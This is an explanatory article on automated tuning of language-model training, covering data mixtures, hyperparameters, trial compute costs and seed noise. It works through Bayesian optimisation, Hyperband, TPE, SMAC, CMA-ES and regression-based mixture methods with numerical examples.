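# Automated tuning of language-model training: data mixtures, hyperparameters and the pace of AI progress

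## What must be set before training, and what each trial costs

Automated tuning uses algorithms, rather than expert judgement alone, to choose the settings for training a large language model. Before the main training run, a developer must decide what text to use and in what proportions, how large to make the model, and how strongly each training step should change it. The only sure way to test such a decision is to train a model with it and measure the result. Training is expensive, so the aim is to find good settings in few trials.

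Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of how the company trained its open model SmolLM3, reports that English takes about 1.5 tokens per word with the tokenizer (the program that splits up the text) of Meta's Llama 3. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts; SmolLM3 has 3 billion. During pretraining, the long first phase, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on narrower data, such as solved mathematics problems.

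Developers track progress with the validation loss. They keep some text out of training, record the probability p that the model assigns to each actual next token in that text, and average −ln p. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in ten.

Loss per token is a poor way to compare models with different tokenizers, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Bits per byte instead measures loss relative to the amount of text. It is the loss divided by ln 2, which converts it to bits, and then by the average number of bytes per token (a byte is roughly one English letter). *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. A loss of 2.0 with the small vocabulary is then 1.20 bits per byte, while a loss of 2.5 with the large one is 0.97, so the model with the higher loss per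 token predicts the text better. Bits per byte does not entirely remove the tokenizer's effect. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed it for untrained models that give every token the same probability, and the scores still varied with vocabulary size, with the best near 24,000 tokens on English web text. Comparing two data mixtures under the same tokenizer avoids this problem.

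Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly, is closer to what developers want than loss is, but the two do not always move together. Hugging Face notes that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. Some studies of data mixtures use a measure that combines the two approaches. For example, *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a mixing method from the Allen Institute for AI, measures bits per byte only on the correct answers to 52 benchmark tasks.

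### The settings

A data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each domain, meaning each source or topic. Hugging Face's standard recipe for small tests takes 0.7 of its tokens from educational web pages, 0.2 from Python code and 0.1 from mathematics. For 45 billion tokens, those shares are 31.5 billion, 9 billion and 4.5 billion. Shares cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the possible mixtures of three domains form a triangle. Each corner is a single domain, the centre is an equal mix of all three, and the recipe above is a point towards the web corner. Mathematicians call the equivalent shape for any number of domains a simplex.

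More code in the training mixture means less of something else. When Hugging Face tried 25% code for SmolLM3, scores on English benchmarks dropped, and the team settled on 10%. The team also had only 54 billion tokens of mathematics for a first stage of 8 to 9 trillion, so a share above 3% would have meant training on the same text more than five times.

Hyperparameters are the numbers a developer sets before training, unlike the parameters, which the model learns during training. The learning rate scales the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Hugging Face tried four learning rates on a 1-billion-parameter model. At 0.05 the loss shot up and never recovered, at 0.0001 training was very slow, and 0.0005 and 0.005 worked about equally well. Batch size is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, often millions of tokens. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly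 towards zero at each step. Depth is the number of layers in the network, and width is the number of values that represent a token inside a layer. Together they largely determine the parameter count, and therefore the cost. The 1-billion-parameter model has sixteen layers of width 2,048.

### Why the search is blind

No known formula gives the final performance from these settings. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) formulates the mixture problem as one minimisation inside another. The inner one is training, which searches for the parameters with the lowest training loss under a given mixture. The outer one searches for the mixture whose trained parameters have the lowest validation loss, and each step requires a complete training run.

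Training follows gradients, which show how to change each parameter to lower the loss. In practice, the settings can't be tuned this way. Calculating the slope of the final loss with respect to the learning rate would require tracing the rate's effect through every update of the run, perhaps 20,000 of them, and the number of layers has no slope at all because it can only be a whole number. *BoLT* (Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems built from real language-model experiments, therefore treats tuning as black-box optimisation, in which one can only try an input and observe the output, and each observation requires a training run.

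That observation is also noisy. A number called the seed controls a run's random choices, which are the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of the same 300-million-parameter recipe with different seeds, and the loss varied with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of nearly 0.012, so one run of each setting will not reliably show which is better when their true losses are 0.01 apart. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, found much less noise at 134 million parameters, between 0.0003 and 0.0014. At the other extreme, *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte for five-minute runs on a desktop computer. It also cites an estimate, from 693 repeats of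 unchanged code on a training benchmark, that a check with a single seed would accept about one in seven useless changes as improvements. Because noise varies so much between set-ups, anyone tuning a model has to measure it in their own first.

Benchmark scores are even noisier. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, scored the last 30 saved versions of a single 1-billion-parameter run on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, and accuracy spanned a range of 1.7 percentage points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy across seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed. An average over many tests varies less. The baseline in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds. Even so, one run is not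 enough to show that a tuning method improves such an average by half a point.

### The price of one trial

A simple rule gives the arithmetic that a training run requires:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). The 6 is approximate. It is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to compute the correction.

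Estimating the compute for a trial also requires a ratio of tokens to parameters, usually 20. This figure comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models. They concluded that, for compute-optimal training, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also found a ratio of about 20, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found 10 to 12 on newer text datasets.

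At 20 tokens per parameter the rule becomes C ≈ 120 × N², so a model twice as large takes four times as many operations to train. The last column below converts operations into hours on one Nvidia H100 chip (GPU). It uses the speed implied by Hugging Face's 1-billion-parameter tests, which took a day and a half on eight chips to process 45 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours |
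| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 million | 600 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1 (about 7 minutes) |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 130 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 630,000 |

The hours are rough estimates, since very small models leave much of a chip idle and very large ones lose time passing data between chips. The ratios matter more than the exact hours. One trial at 70 billion parameters takes as much compute as 4,900 trials at 1 billion, or more than five million at 30 million. The 70-billion-parameter trial would take over two months on the 384 chips that trained SmolLM3, and Hoffmann and colleagues say it is usually feasible to train models of that class only once.

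Final runs today use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use afterwards. Huang and colleagues checked 257 released models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary ("dense") models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. The table therefore understates what many final runs cost.

### Guesses, grids and random draws

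To tune a model by hand, Hugging Face advises starting with the settings of a proven model and changing one thing at a time. Each change that helps is kept, and the next is tested against the improved version. Its team ran over 100 such trials for SmolLM3 and chose the data mixture in the same way, for example by trying five ratios between two collections of web text. In earlier projects, the team had found automatic mixing methods no better than careful manual trials. The SmolLM3 trials took 115,200 GPU-hours, and an unplanned restart and its debugging took another 46,080, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

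Changing one setting at a time shows what caused an improvement, but it can miss settings that only work together, such as batch size and learning rate. A common rule of thumb is to double the learning rate when the batch size quadruples, so a developer who enlarges the batch and leaves the learning rate alone may reject a change that would have helped with a higher learning rate.

In grid search, the developer picks a few values for each setting and trains a model at every combination, so the number of trials is the product of the numbers of values. Ten values for each of six settings require a million runs. At 1 billion parameters, those runs would use about 200 times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter run they were meant to improve. Even at 30 million parameters, they would use nearly a fifth of that run's compute, which would take a single GPU thirteen years. A seventh setting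 with ten values would multiply the number of runs by ten. The number of possible data mixtures also grows quickly. If proportions vary in steps of one tenth, three domains allow 66 mixtures, while the 24 topics in one of the *Olmix* experiments by Chen and colleagues allow about 93 million.

Random search draws every setting at random within its range, for as many trials as resources permit. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explained why this usually beats a grid of the same size. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it in nine trials, whereas random search tests nine. The advantage grows with the number of settings. With 60 trials and six settings, a grid can test only about two values of each setting, while random search tests 60.

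How many draws are enough depends on how many settings matter and how forgiving they are. Say that a good result requires each of m important settings to land in the right half of its range. One draw succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, and for a 95% chance of at least one success the number of draws K must satisfy

K ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 2⁻ᵐ),

a condition given in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024). Two important settings need 11 draws and six need 191, however many unimportant ones come along. But if all six have to fall within the right tenth of their range, the answer is about three million, and random search is no better off than the grid.

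Bergstra and Bengio also compared random search with an expert who had combined manual and grid search to tune deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, with 32 settings. Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one, so it is a respectable baseline that is easy to run. However, each draw ignores the results of all the earlier ones. Bayesian optimisation uses those results, usually through a statistical model called a Gaussian process.

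### Cheaper trials, and two kinds of saving

Developers also reduce the compute used for each trial, accepting that it will then resemble the full run less closely (have lower fidelity). A proxy model is a small model that a developer trains to learn which settings will suit a larger target model. It only approximates the target's behaviour, so the best mixture for the proxy may not be the best for the target.

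A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs of several sizes, that predicts how the loss or the best setting changes as models and data grow. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could get below, and the other two terms shrink as N and D increase.

Reports on better tuning often fail to distinguish search speedup from compute-efficiency gain. Search speedup is how many times less compute one method uses on trials than another to find equally good settings. Compute-efficiency gain is how many times less training compute a better recipe needs to reach the same performance. A method that finds the usual settings with a tenth of the trials has a search speedup of ten but a compute-efficiency gain of one, because the final run still needs as much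 compute as before.

*Olmix* reports both a search speedup and a compute-efficiency gain. After a series of changes to the available data, its lower-compute procedure needed 74% fewer proxy runs than a full new search and captured 95% of the full search's improvement. That is a search speedup of about 3.8, or slightly less given the smaller improvement. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture from this family of procedures also matched the final performance of an untuned mixture, with domains in proportion to their size, in about a third as many steps. This is a compute-efficiency gain of 3.05, though a laboratory that already adjusts its mixture by hand should expect a smaller one. A search speedup leads to a compute-efficiency gain only if the laboratory spends the saved compute on more trials and those trials find a better recipe.

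## How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next run

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier training runs to choose the settings for the next one. It first fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried run and takes little compute to run. It then rates candidate settings with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful a run with those settings would be. The developer trains a language model with the top-rated settings. Bayesian optimisation then adds the result to its data and repeats the process.

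*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) also describes how the process starts and ends. The first few runs test random or evenly spread settings to give the surrogate data to fit. When the budget runs out, typically after a few hundred runs at most, the developer takes either the best settings tested or the settings with the best predicted score. Engineers have used Bayesian optimisation to design systems since the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers widely adopted it after 2012, when Jasper Snoek and colleagues showed that it could tune neural networks.

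### Predictions with error bars

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The function here is f, which gives a score f(x) for each setting x. For any finite list of settings, the process gives the scores a joint normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Two choices define it. The mean function is the predicted score before any run, often a constant and here zero. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores at two settings, so it determines how much a run at one reveals about the other. A common choice is the radial-basis kernel:

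k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two settings. The variance s² sets how far scores tend to differ from the mean, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between the scores at two settings falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ.

Suppose n runs have given the scores y = (y₁, …, yₙ). Let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of runs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between a new setting x and each run. If there is no noise, the score at x has a normal distribution whose mean and variance *A Unified Framework for Entropy Search and Expected Improvement in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) writes as

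μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Statisticians call these the posterior mean and variance, because they take the data into account. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. Nearby runs tend to get large weights, and K⁻¹ corrects for runs that largely repeat one another. The variance is s² minus the part the runs explain, so it is zero at a setting already tested and close to s² far from every tested setting. The scores do not appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on which settings were tested.

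### A worked example

Let x be the share of code in a data mixture. Each run gets a score without noise, and higher is better. The kernel has variance 1 and length-scale ℓ = 0.2, so 2ℓ² = 0.08. The run at x = 0.2 scored 0, and the run at x = 0.6 scored 1. The third run will be at either x = 0.4 or x = 0.8.

The kernel value between the two existing runs is exp(−0.4²/0.08) = exp(−2) = 0.135. For each candidate x, solving K v = k(x) gives two weights, v₁ and v₂. The posterior mean is v₁y₁ + v₂y₂, and the variance is 1 − v₁k(x, 0.2) − v₂k(x, 0.6).

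The candidate 0.4 lies 0.2 away from both runs, so both of its kernel values are exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The equations are

v₁ + 0.135 v₂ = 0.607

0.135 v₁ + v₂ = 0.607

and each weight comes out at 0.534. The mean is 0.534 × 0 + 0.534 × 1 = 0.53. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.534 × 0.607 = 0.352, which makes the standard deviation 0.59.

For 0.8, the kernel values are exp(−4.5) = 0.011 and 0.607, and the weights are −0.072 and 0.616. The mean is 0.62. The variance is 1 + 0.072 × 0.011 − 0.616 × 0.607 = 0.627, and the standard deviation is 0.79. This error bar is wider because 0.8 has a run on only one side.

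The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a run would beat the best score so far, b, counting a worse score as zero. For a normal distribution it has a closed form:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − b, 0)] = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. In this example, b = 1.

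At 0.4, z = −0.466/0.593 = −0.785, so Φ = 0.216 and φ = 0.293. Expected improvement is −0.466 × 0.216 + 0.593 × 0.293 = 0.07. At 0.8, z = −0.485, Φ = 0.314 and φ = 0.355, so expected improvement is −0.384 × 0.314 + 0.792 × 0.355 = 0.16. Both predictions are below the best score, but a run at 0.8 has a 31% chance of beating it, compared with 22% at 0.4, and would probably beat it by a larger margin, so the third run uses 0.8. A search over the whole range would have picked almost the same point, since expected improvement peaks at about 0.78.

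### Other ways to rate a candidate

The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x)

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, explain this rule as a compromise between two poor ones. Picking the setting with the highest mean tends to get stuck near the first good result; in the example it would choose 0.61, beside the best run. Picking the setting with the largest uncertainty uses runs on regions unlikely to contain the best setting. They also proved that with a suitable, slowly growing β, the average shortfall from the best possible score goes to zero. But the proof needs a large β. With 101 candidates and a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, the weight √β for the third run would be 4.4, which would put the run at about 0.95, far from anything tested, whereas a weight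 of 2 selects a point near 0.85.

Max-value entropy search rates a run by how much it would reveal about the top score y*, the unknown maximum of f. Its measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is large for a spread-out distribution and small for a narrow one. Wang and Jegelka (2017), in *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization*, use the fact that a run tells as much about y* as y* would tell about the run. If someone revealed y*, the prediction at x would lose its upper tail, because no score can exceed the maximum. The resulting fall in entropy is

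MES(x) ≈ average over sampled y* of [ γ φ(γ) / 2Φ(γ) − ln Φ(γ) ], where γ = (y* − μ)/σ

The method samples y* by drawing whole functions from the Gaussian process and recording the maximum of each, or by using a faster approximation. Earlier entropy methods used the location of the maximum, which has as many dimensions as there are settings. The top score is a single number, so the newer calculation takes far less computation. Wang and Jegelka found that the newer method was typically at least as good at finding the optimum. They also proved that with only one sampled y* it makes the same choice as the upper confidence bound with a particular β.

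The table gives all three scores for four candidates, with √β = 2 and a single sampled top score of 1.5.

| Share of code | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound | Max-value entropy search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.07 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 1.72 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 2.20 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 2.12 | 0.20 |

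The settings 0 and 0.8 are equally uncertain, and 0.8 ranks higher because its mean is higher. The setting 1.0 is the most uncertain of the four, but its mean is too low for it to be chosen.

Suppose the run at 0.8 scores 0.5. With three runs in the data, the prediction at 0.7 becomes 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and its expected improvement drops from 0.14 to 0.01. Expected improvement now peaks at 0.09 near 0.47, on the other side of the best run, so the fourth run goes there.

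All these numbers depend on the length-scale. With ℓ = 1 instead of 0.2, the first two runs would have given a predicted mean of 1.41 at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The surrogate would have extended the upward trend in a nearly straight line, and the score of 0.5 would have been eleven standard deviations below that mean. The right ℓ isn't known in advance, so the usual approach is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of ℓ and s² that make the observed scores most probable. Frazier also describes adding a prior that rules out unreasonable values, and averaging predictions over many plausible values. With only a few runs, averaging is the safest of these, since a single fitted value can be badly wrong.

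Expected improvement also has a numerical weakness. If a candidate's predicted score is forty standard deviations below the best score so far, its expected improvement is roughly e⁻⁸⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The computed value is then zero for every candidate over large regions, so the search for the best one has no slope to follow. A variant called LogEI avoids the rounding by computing the logarithm directly. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) cites work in which LogEI did significantly better than plain expected improvement.

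### Choosing the size of the trial as well

So far every trial has cost the same. A developer who can also train smaller models has to choose a size m for each run along with its settings. A Gaussian process can cover both if its kernel is a product:

k((x, m), (x′, m′)) = k_settings(x, x′) × k_size(m, m′)

A kernel can have one factor for a run's settings and another for its size, so that two runs are closely related only if both are similar. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of kernel for data mixtures. *Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025), a study from Columbia University, does too, and adds a third factor for the number of training steps.

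Suppose the size factor between a 30-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter one is 0.8, and no runs exist yet. One noise-free run of the small model at x cuts the variance of the large model's score at x from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A noise-free run of the large model cuts it to zero but uses about 1,100 times as much compute, so the small run removes about 700 times as much variance per unit of compute. Under a product kernel, that one small run gives all the information small runs can provide about the large model's score at x, so only runs of larger models can reduce the remaining 0.36. A sensible search therefore starts with many small runs and moves to larger models once further small runs would add little information.

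To make that trade automatically, the acquisition function has to take cost into account. Expected improvement adapts badly, as Frazier points out, because a small model never improves on the best score of the large one, so its expected improvement is zero by definition. Yen and colleagues get round this by comparing every run with the best score seen at any size and dividing by cost, which is simple but credits small models with improvements that may not carry over. Max-value entropy search adapts more naturally. Takeno, Fukuoka and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Max-value Entropy Search and its parallelization*, rate each pair of settings and size by

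a(x, m) = (information about the top score of the largest model) / (cost of a run at size m)

A small model can score well on this measure without ever having the best result itself.

Dividing information value by compute can go wrong when a run uses almost no compute. Suppose a full run has an information value of 0.05 and uses 1 unit of compute, while a run a thousandth as long has a value of 0.0001. The ratios are 0.05 and 0.1, so the method would choose the nearly worthless run, possibly repeatedly. *Practical Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Wu, Toscano-Palmerin and colleagues, 2019) shows that under ordinary kernels even a run with no training has an information value above zero. Earlier methods added a fixed amount to the compute counted for every trial, but that amount then needed tuning itself. Wu and colleagues instead count only the value that a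 run adds beyond what zero-length runs would provide.

A single training run can give results for many training lengths but only one model size. A run of 20,000 steps passes through step 5,000, so measuring the loss during training gives a result for every shorter length with almost no extra compute. A developer can also save the model at step 5,000 and later train it for only the remaining 15,000 steps. Models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters are separate networks, and each needs its own training run. Getting results at five lengths therefore takes as much compute as the longest run, whereas getting results at five sizes takes the compute of all five runs combined. Yen and colleagues note this difference but leave methods that exploit it to future work.

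Developers of language models usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the end of training, and the loss falls noticeably as they do. The loss at step 5,000 of a 20,000-step run is therefore higher than a run planned for 5,000 steps would reach. It is still useful for comparing two runs with the same plan at the same step, which is what early stopping requires.

### Stopping bad runs early

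Hyperband saves compute by abandoning poor runs, and in its basic form it uses no surrogate. It is built on successive halving, which starts many random settings, trains each briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats until one remains. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that keeps a third each time. It starts 81 settings for 1 unit of training each, then continues 27 to 3 units, 9 to 9 units, 3 to 27 units and 1 to 81 units. Even if every run restarts from scratch, each round uses 81 units and the total is 405, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 settings fully.

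The risk is that the eventual winner starts slowly. Two runs can be safely compared only when each one's distance from its final loss is less than half the gap between the two final losses. If the final losses differ by 0.01, each run must be within 0.005 of its own. Nobody knows beforehand how soon that happens, so it is unclear whether to start many settings with little training or a few with more. Hyperband therefore tries five versions in turn. In the same example, the other four start 27 settings at 3 units each, 9 at 9, 6 at 27 and 5 at the full 81, and the last of these is ordinary random search. Together, the five versions test 128 settings using 1,701 units, as much training as 21 full runs.

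Li and colleagues tuned eight settings of an image-recognition network on three data sets, with enough compute for 50 full runs per method. Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search. It was also more than ten times faster than the standard Bayesian methods on two of the data sets, but they were competitive with it on the third. The standard Bayesian methods trained every model to the end, so the comparison mostly measures the value of stopping early. A Bayesian method with its own stopping rule beat Hyperband on the third data set. *DEHB* (2021) points out that Hyperband draws its settings at random and learns nothing from earlier ones, so it can fall behind in longer searches. A method called BOHB addresses this by using a surrogate, described next, to propose the settings and Hyperband to set how long each model trains.

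### Three rivals

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models which settings good runs tend to have, whereas a Gaussian process predicts the score a setting will get. TPE splits past runs into a good group, say the best 10%, and the rest. It then estimates each group's density across the range of settings by placing a small bump at every run and adding the bumps up. If l(x) is the density of the good runs and g(x) that of the others, TPE next tries the setting where l(x)/g(x) is highest. By Bayes' rule, a setting four times as dense among the good runs as among the rest has a 31% chance of landing in the top 10%. "Tree-structured" refers to hyperparameters that exist only for some values of another. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) gives the example of a third layer's dropout rate (the share of values that training randomly blanks out), which has no meaning in a two-layer network.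 TPE handles such cases easily, and *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* adds that it is simple to run in parallel. It is the main Bayesian method in Optuna, a popular tuning library. In its original form, TPE fits a separate density to each hyperparameter, so it can miss values that only work together, such as a large batch with a high learning rate.

SMAC (Sequential Model-based Algorithm Configuration) replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict a score through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the learning rate above 0.001?". Each tree is fitted to a different random sample of the past runs. SMAC computes expected improvement using the average of the trees' predictions as μ and their spread as σ. Trees work well with categorical settings, such as the choice of optimizer, and with abrupt changes in the score.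 Their error bars are less dependable. Beyond the last run in some direction, every tree repeats its last prediction, so the spread need not grow with distance as it does for a Gaussian process. The current version, SMAC3, can also fit its surrogate to the logarithm of the loss. Its documentation calls the resulting form of expected improvement "logEI", but *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) warns that this differs from the LogEI in other libraries, which is the logarithm of expected improvement itself.

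CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, searches without modelling the score. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed it in the 1990s. In each round it draws a group of settings from a normal distribution, tests them all, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the better half. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have recently brought improvement and shrinks it along the others, so it can follow a narrow ridge on which two settings have to change together. It uses only the ranking of the results, so an extremely bad score has the same effect as any other last-place score. The drawback is that it needs many trials. With six settings the standard group size is nine, so ten rounds need 90 runs, and the method often needs many more rounds. It suits trials that need little compute, and large clusters, better than a search limited to thirty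 runs.

### Where the method strains

If noise makes repeated runs at the same setting vary with variance τ², K + τ²I replaces K in both formulas, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and a single run scores 1. The posterior mean at that setting is then 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.45. Without noise they would be 1 and 0. A developer would be in this position if loss had a standard deviation of about 0.016 across candidate recipes and 0.008 across seeds, which is the seed noise that *Pre-training under infinite compute* measured.

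Expected improvement works less well when scores are noisy, because the best score so far may have been lucky. A common fix is to set b to the highest posterior mean among the settings tested. Frazier prefers the knowledge gradient, which measures how much a run would raise the highest posterior mean anywhere in the range. By this measure, it can be worth repeating an old run, or testing a mediocre setting to learn more about a promising one nearby. Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient can perform substantially better than expected improvement when noise is large. Most methods also assume that noise is equally strong at every setting, which is unlikely to hold when the learning rate is close to the point of instability.

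Failed runs cause a different problem. The radial-basis kernel assumes a smooth score, but the loss rose abruptly when Hugging Face's test at a learning rate of 0.05 failed. Recording the enormous loss as it is would distort the surrogate's predictions everywhere, but leaving the run out would keep the surrogate uncertain in that region, and the optimiser might propose it again. Constrained optimisation can address this by using a second model to estimate the probability that a run will succeed, and counting an improvement only if it does. If success and score are independent, the expected improvement is multiplied by the probability of success. In the worked example, a 40% chance of success would reduce the expected improvement at 0.8 from 0.16 to 0.06, and the third run would go to a safer setting.

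Parallel trials weaken the method's main advantage, because it must choose each setting before the results of the others are in. Without a correction, every idle machine would receive the same proposal. One shortcut is to pretend that a trial in progress has already returned its predicted score. In the worked example, with 0.8 still training and a placeholder of 0.62, expected improvement at 0.8 falls to zero and a second machine gets a setting near 0.47. Takeno and colleagues average over the possible results of the unfinished runs instead of assuming one. They also let each machine start its next trial as soon as it is free, which matters when small models finish long before large ones. Frazier mentions an implementation that chose as many as 128 trials at once. A batch that large saves days of waiting, but all 128 choices use the same earlier results, so finding an equally good setting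 usually takes more compute than running trials one at a time.

Fitting the Gaussian process also takes more computation as the number of runs grows, but this hardly matters for language models. Li and colleagues note that fitting takes on the order of n³ operations for n runs. That is about 27 million operations for 300 runs, whereas training a single 30-million-parameter model takes 10¹⁷.

The best-known limit is the number of settings, which Frazier puts at about 20. Adding settings makes the points in the search space further apart. The average squared distance between two random points in a range from 0 to 1 is one sixth, and every further setting adds another sixth. With ℓ = 0.2, the kernel value at that typical distance is 0.12 for one setting and 0.000004 for six. Each run then gives almost no information about the others, and the search is close to random.

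More recent work suggests that much of the trouble came from poor defaults. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) traced many failures to how the length-scale is fitted. Software starts from a short length-scale and adjusts it by following the slope of the likelihood. In many dimensions, all the kernel values are nearly zero at the start, so the slope vanishes and the length-scale stays where it began. Starting from longer values, or scaling them with the square root of the number of settings, let simple versions match or beat specialised ones on real problems. With a thousand settings and a few hundred runs, Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the good results to local search, in which new trials change only some of the best run's settings, rather than to an accurate surrogate. The results therefore do not show that a Gaussian process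 can learn a complicated function of that many settings from so few runs.

Data mixtures avoid the distance problem because their shares must add up to one, which brings random mixtures closer together as the number of domains grows. For 24 domains, the average squared distance between mixtures is only 0.08, and with ℓ = 0.2 the kernel value at that distance is still 0.38. The result of one run can therefore help predict the scores of other mixtures, but the surrogate still has to use a limited number of runs to estimate how the score changes in 23 independent directions.

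## Predicting the best data mixture from a batch of small models

Bayesian optimisation uses the result of each run to choose the next, but the method most used in open model development sets all the runs at the start. A developer draws a batch of random data mixtures, trains a small proxy model on each, and fits a regression, a formula that predicts performance from each domain's share of the data. The developer then trains the target model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The proxy models can all train at the same time, and the formula takes almost no compute to evaluate. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) predicted the scores of a million mixtures in less than ten seconds of processor time.

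### The log-linear formula

A common choice of formula is the log-linear one. For task i and m domains with shares p₁ to pₘ, it predicts a loss of

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

The constant cᵢ is the loss that no mixture can get below. The more domain j helps with task i, the more negative Aᵢⱼ is. Each task has m + 1 unknowns, so the batch needs at least m + 1 runs.

Suppose there are three domains (web text, code and mathematics) and three tasks, and the batch has given these formulas for bits per byte:

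questions = 0.4 + exp(−0.9 web + 0.1 code + 0.1 maths)

coding = 0.4 + exp(−web − 4 code − maths)

mathematics = 0.4 + exp(−web − code − 4 maths)

| Web / code / maths | Questions | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% / 0 / 0 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.781 |
| Equal thirds | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.754 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.737 |

The last row is the best mixture. From there, moving a few tokens from web text to code raises the loss on questions by as much as it lowers the loss on coding. Each task's formula has its minimum at a corner of the triangle, where all the tokens come from one domain, because the exponent is linear in the shares. The best mixture combines domains only because the score averages several tasks. A developer who fitted one log-linear formula directly to the average score would choose a single domain, unless another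 rule limited the shares.

### From DoReMi to RegMix

DoReMi (2023), by Xie and colleagues, used one long proxy run instead of a batch, with an algorithm that shifted weight during the run towards domains where the proxy's loss was furthest above that of a reference model. The resulting weights then set the data mixture for the large model. Data Mixing Laws (2024), by Ye and colleagues, introduced the exponential formula, in a version that sums several exponential terms. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, explain that this formula holds for one model size and one training length, so Ye and colleagues needed separate scaling laws to extend it to larger models.

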